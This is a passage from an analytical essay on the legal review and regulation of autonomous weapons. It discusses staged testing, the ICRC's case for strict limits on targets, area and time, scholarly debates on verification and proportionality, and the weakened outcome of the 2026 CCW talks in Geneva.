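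Supporters of legal review accept that current practice is weak. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that few states have much experience of reviewing such weapons and that no standard methods exist. They still think a properly conducted review can stop inherently unlawful systems and restrict others to circumstances in which they reliably comply with the law. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) draws on other kinds of regulation to suggest reviews in several phases, automatic further reviews when new evidence of harm appears, and independent bodies to enforce the results.

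In a staged review, a weapon might go through simulations, then trials on a range, and then limited use against objects while an operator watches and can stop it. After each stage, the reviewers would decide whether the evidence justified the next. If the operator had no reason to intervene in 300 supervised firings, the failure rate in those conditions would be below about 1 percent. That figure would not apply to a different kind of target or a more crowded place, so extending the weapon's use to either would require new trials. CSIS recommends that the US military gain experience with autonomy in its own exercises, arguing that indefinite caution carries its own risks when Russia is learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Exercises could supply many of the trials without testing weapons in populated areas.

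The two camps disagree more about what should happen in the meantime than about methods. Human Rights Watch also wants states to develop common practices for testing and legal review, but it would suspend the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. The ICRC considers rigorous reviews essential but not a substitute for new international limits.

Speed is the hardest problem for repeated review. Participants in the Lieber Institute's scenario expected that an army might have to update its software within hours of seeing tyres on tanks. Even at five minutes each, 3,000 new trials would take more than ten days of continuous work. Simulated trials are much faster, but they help only if the simulated tyres produce sensor data similar to that from real ones.

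The army has some choice about which risk to take while it waits. A weapon that no longer recognises tanks is of little military use, but that failure does not endanger civilians. The repair could, because software that has learned to accept vehicles covered in tyres as tanks may also accept a farm trailer carrying tyres. With only a few hours available, the testers should therefore spend most of their trials on harmless things that the new version might mistake for a tank.

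Reviewers could also agree beforehand on which updates may take effect immediately. An update that only makes an attacking weapon reject more targets cannot cause a strike that the old version would not have made, unless the weapon then attacks something else instead. An update that makes it accept more targets would have to wait for new tests and a new review. Retraining a neural network does not fit neatly into either group, because it can change the response to any image, including ones the engineers did not mean to affect. Engineers who need an immediate change can leave the network alone and add a separate filter that can cancel a match but never create one.

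## Limiting targets, places and times so that people judge in advance

A filter that can only cancel matches narrows what a weapon may attack. A commander can narrow it much further without changing the software, by limiting what the weapon may target, where it may operate and how long it stays active. If those limits leave only a few possible outcomes, the commander can consider each one before launch, and the weapon no longer needs its own formula for excessive harm.

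### From unknown targets to strict limits

The ICRC presents such limits as a consequence of existing law. Its argument has five steps:

1. People, and not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. Nobody intervenes after activation, so people have to make this determination by then.
3. At activation, the user does not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
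4. The user must therefore ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period of operation.
5. Nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

These limits make it easier to judge in advance, partly because they leave fewer cases to consider. Allowing only one kind of object, four locations and five time periods cuts the 20,000 combinations in the earlier example to 20, which a commander and a lawyer could review in an afternoon.

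The ICRC wants a treaty to impose several limits together. Autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying, or a bridge they are about to cross, is a target only because of how the enemy uses or intends to use it, and it may stop being one while the weapon is in the air. A tank's status is much more stable. The treaty would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many strikes it makes, and would confine its use to situations without civilians. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

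This proposal would ban outright weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. The ban on targeting people follows from the same argument, because no limit on place or time reduces human behaviour to a short list. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get help. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as an offer to talk.

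States have limited weapons in similar ways before. A 1907 treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Rules from 1996 call for fencing and monitoring landmines and limiting how long they keep working. These precedents give the proposal only mixed support, because most states soon decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them.

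### Whether "all possible strikes" asks too much

Taken literally, the fourth step would forbid every autonomous weapon. A software fault could make a ship's gun fire at an airliner, and no limit on the gun's use makes that impossible. The legal standard for human attackers is less strict. Gunners may shell a barracks even though a round could fall short and hit a farmhouse, because the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected.

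The ICRC qualifies its wording by saying that users must account for relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances and be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". On this reading, a "possible" strike is roughly a foreseeable one, which brings the requirement close to the ordinary standard. But the paper gives no figure for how unlikely an unlawful strike must be before a user may disregard it.

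Any such figure would have to allow for scale. If a munition wrongly matches one vehicle in a thousand, a mistake about any particular vehicle is hardly foreseeable. But if it flies past 500 vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 39 percent, which a reasonable commander would foresee. Limits on area and time reduce this chance because the munition passes fewer vehicles. A limit on the number of strikes does not prevent the first mistake, but it stops the weapon from repeating it.

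The word "all" also raises the question of whether every foreseeable strike must be lawful or only the attack on average. Suppose a munition is equally likely to find an armoured vehicle in any of 20 places. Nobody is near 19 of them, but the last is beside a school, where a strike would kill 20 children. The expected toll is one death, which a commander might consider acceptable for an armoured vehicle. The launch still fails the ICRC's test, because the strike beside the school would be excessive.

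By comparison, a crew might fire a long-range missile at a bridge with a one in 20 chance that a bus carrying 20 people will be crossing when it lands. The expected toll is again one death, and the attack may well be lawful. If the crew cannot watch the bridge or delay the strike, it cannot rule out hitting the bus, whereas the munition's user can redraw the boundary to leave out the school, as the duty to take feasible precautions requires. The strict test therefore seems right for any bad outcome that a tighter limit would rule out, but too strict for those that nobody could rule out.

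### What is left to verify after launch

The second step, that people must finish judging by activation, is also open to dispute. The ICRC supports it by treating each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and notes that the 1996 mine rules similarly apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Sari (*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026) argues that the user cannot finish verifying the target at activation.

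Sari starts from how NATO chooses targets. Political leaders first define which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts then identify candidates and gather intelligence on them, and reviewers check whether each one is a lawful target. Those that pass go onto a list in order of priority. Before firing, the attackers must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Each stage removes candidates, so targets are selected gradually rather than at a single moment. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the late stages, such as matching an object to a profile. People have still done much of the selecting, because they chose the category.

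Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. A user who sends a munition to look for tanks has no particular tank to verify at launch, so Sari concludes that the duty continues until the weapon has found one. The user cannot complete a proportionality assessment at launch either, because it requires a verified target.

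This is awkward for the ICRC, because if verification continues after launch and nobody intervenes, either the machine does part of it, contrary to the first step of the argument, or nobody does. How much this matters depends on the limits. If enemy tanks are the only things in the area that could match the target profile, people have settled the legal status of every match beforehand, and the weapon only has to detect one. If civilian trucks could also match, nobody is there to determine whether a given match is a lawful target. One can therefore accept Sari's account of the duty and still favour strict limits, because they determine how much of the verification people can do themselves.

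### Judging proportionality before launch

Even a verified target may have civilians beside it. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, accepts that no machine short of human-level intelligence can judge whether harm to them would be excessive. He thinks software can estimate the harm, which is mostly a matter of physics, but people must value the target and decide how much harm is excessive. He argues that people can sometimes do both hours or days before a strike, and he proposes three ways to use such advance judgements.

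The simplest limit is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians to harm. Zając thinks almost all air combat and most naval combat meet this condition, as does combat in some deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso has objected that such caution would make the weapons pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that military planners now want control of the air and sea most, and that a single aircraft could fly autonomously in empty areas and carry a pilot for complicated attacks on the ground. This answers Amoroso's objection, but it is harder to establish that an area is empty and will stay empty, since fishing boats cross war zones and herders live in deserts.

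In the second method, commanders choose a specific target and set the maximum number of civilian deaths they would accept to destroy it. The machine estimates the toll when it arrives and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Human pilots already carry out strikes under such instructions, but Zając points out that a pilot may lower the estimate out of a desire for the mission to succeed, a motive that software lacks. How quickly the commander's judgement goes out of date depends on the target. A railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour.

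This method is sound within limits, but it works mainly by returning the choice of target to people. When a commander picks the one object a weapon is sent against, the weapon decides only whether to complete the strike. It no longer selects its target, so it mostly falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

The third method does leave the choice of target to the machine. Commanders put a "price tag" on a class of targets in one sector, for a few days at a time. They might decide, for example, that until Thursday the destruction of any enemy tank in a certain valley justifies at most one civilian death. A particular tank may be worth more than that because it blocks an important road, but the machine cannot take this into account. Zając therefore expects price tags to make machines more restrained than soldiers.

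He answers several critics of the idea:

- Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment is worth. Zając replies that people can often do so a few hours ahead, since otherwise armies could not use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to arrive. The comparison supports a delay of minutes better than one of days.
- Louise Doswald-Beck held that one cannot say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact number exists, but thinks reasonable people would accept that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually is not.
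- Amoroso objects that a price tag ignores which civilians would die, as well as indirect harm. Zając denies that some civilians' lives count for more than others'. To deal with indirect harm, he would have staff load the locations of hospitals, power stations and waterworks into the weapon's memory and restrict attacks near them.
- To the complaint that following a formula is inhuman, he replies that doctors already use rules written beforehand for emergency triage and for distributing vaccines.

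The reply to Doswald-Beck works only when the limit on civilian deaths is low. Experts gave very different limits for the same headquarters, so a limit of 50 deaths would be as arbitrary as any other coefficient. A limit of one death for a tank avoids most of that disagreement, although it would not satisfy people who think the strike should kill no civilians.

Some tanks are also worth less than their price tag. Zając gives the examples of a tank that its crew has abandoned and an enemy force that is about to surrender. Destroying such a tank achieves little or nothing, so the price tag would permit a civilian death for almost no gain. He replies that soldiers make the same mistake and that commanders must allow for it. Commanders can lower the price tag if they know how common abandoned tanks are in the valley, but an enemy who learns about the weapon can defeat this precaution by towing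 wrecks into a village.

A preset limit on civilian deaths for each target also fails to address necessity. Suppose the munition finds a working tank just as a cyclist is passing. One death is within the limit, so the munition may fire at once, although the cyclist would be clear in ten seconds. The designers have to add a separate instruction to look for a less harmful moment or angle. Zając expects machines to take better precautions than soldiers because they can wait and risk being destroyed, but they will do this only if someone programs them to. Without that instruction, the limit serves as permission to kill, as a casualty cut-off does when officers treat it that way.

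### A ship at sea and a munition over a town

The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. According to Sari, it searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit them, all without operator input during the engagement. The table compares a gun of this kind, on a ship in open sea, with a hypothetical munition that circles over a town for four hours, searching for armoured personnel carriers within five kilometres of its centre.

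| | Gun defending a ship | Munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | Incoming missiles | Armoured personnel carriers |
| What else might match | An aircraft on a similar course | A carrier full of wounded soldiers, or one that friendly troops have captured |
| Area | The sea and air close to the ship | About 79 square kilometres of streets |
| Age of the user's information at the strike | Seconds, if the crew is watching | Up to four hours |
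| Civilians nearby | Rarely, and the crew can look for them on radar | Thousands, constantly moving |
| People in the target | None | A crew and perhaps passengers |

The ship's crew can go through the possible mistakes in advance, such as firing at an airliner or a friendly helicopter, or hitting another vessel with stray rounds. They can prevent most of these by keeping away from air routes, blocking the gun from firing in certain directions and switching it off when a friendly helicopter approaches. Testing can measure the small risk of error that remains.

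The munition's user might launch it at six in the morning, when the streets are empty. By eight, children are walking to school and the market is open. A carrier may stop beside a petrol station or a queue for bread. The user can foresee such events, but not which of them will be happening next to a carrier when the munition finds one. The ICRC adds that damage to a city's infrastructure can cause many kinds of indirect harm, which the user would have to foresee for every street.

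Much stricter limits could make it possible to judge the attack. Suppose the munition may strike once, on a one-kilometre stretch of road 100 metres wide, within 15 minutes of launch. The area is nearly 800 times smaller and the time 16 times shorter, and the user can inspect the whole stretch with a drone just before launch. But a user with a drone over the road could usually pick out the carrier too, and would then have little need for a weapon that chooses its own target. In a town, limits strict enough for people to judge every strike tend to remove the reason for using autonomy. The main exception is when the enemy is jamming the radio link, so the user can see the road before launch but cannot guide the munition afterwards.

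### The people inside the target

The gun is an easy case because civilians are seldom nearby and nobody is inside the missiles it targets. Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians guarantees only the first condition. Tanks, fighter jets and warships are military by nature, but they usually have crews. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly would not protect these crews, because the weapon's target is the vehicle.

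Suppose an autonomous torpedo waits in an empty stretch of sea and sinks any enemy patrol boat of a certain type. A boat with twelve conscripts aboard passes on its way to port for repairs. No civilian is within 50 kilometres, so the expected incidental harm is zero and the attack automatically passes the legal test of proportionality. The attack may still be unnecessary, if blocking the port or ordering the boat to stop would have kept the boat out of the fighting just as well. It may also be disproportionate in the narrow sense, if the conscripts pose too little threat to be liable to be killed. If they are trying to surrender, sinking the boat could also be illegal, but the torpedo can't detect a surrender because its target profile contains only the sound of the engine.

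Zając's three methods do not cover any of this, because they concern harm to civilians and others with protected status. He also excludes soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender among comrades who are still fighting, because he argues that counting them would give their side an unfair military benefit. That reason does not apply to a boat whose whole crew has stopped fighting.

Commanders can sometimes judge in advance whether force against combatants is necessary. An officer facing an armoured assault in a desert may have good reason to believe that, for the next hour, nothing less harmful will stop any tank heading for the line. That belief stops being reasonable once the assault collapses and the crews turn back. Limits on place and time alone would not account for this change. The officer could also restrict the weapon to tanks moving towards the line, since a target profile can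 include direction of travel, and switch it off when the assault ends.

Narrow proportionality is harder to settle with these limits. No boundary on a map separates volunteers from conscripts, or soldiers who threaten many people from those who threaten hardly anyone. At best, the commander can judge how much harm a typical crew in that sector is liable to, and some crews will be liable to less. The problem can be avoided only by restricting autonomous weapons to targets with nobody inside, such as missiles, drones and unattended radars. This would be stricter than the ICRC's proposal and would rule out attacks on most tanks and ships.

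### What states decided in Geneva

States discuss these limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

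The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that both had opposed new binding rules at talks earlier in the year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

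The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and its legal force is still undecided. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both sides accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they differ over what it already requires. The ICRC derives most of its limits from existing law, and wants a treaty partly because states disagree about whether the limits follow from that law. A state that says existing law is enough could therefore accept all of these limits or none of them.

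The expert group's 2023 report said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention and would have to stay within a defined perimeter. It would also need a way for people to deactivate it in time, a mechanism that destroys or disables it, or both.

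"Adequately" is a weaker standard than "any and all possible strikes", and it avoids forbidding every weapon that could ever malfunction. But these clauses set no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. A government could claim that the munition over the town complies because its users have set a five-kilometre perimeter and a four-hour period. The group produced a newer version of the draft in June 2026, and Løvold describes the report it adopted in September as heavily watered down.

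Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and the number of victims has fallen greatly since. But some military powers have refused to give up their mines before their potential adversaries do, and the ICRC says this has hampered efforts to eliminate the mines. If Russia and the United States stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, two of the states most able to build such weapons would be free to set their own limits.
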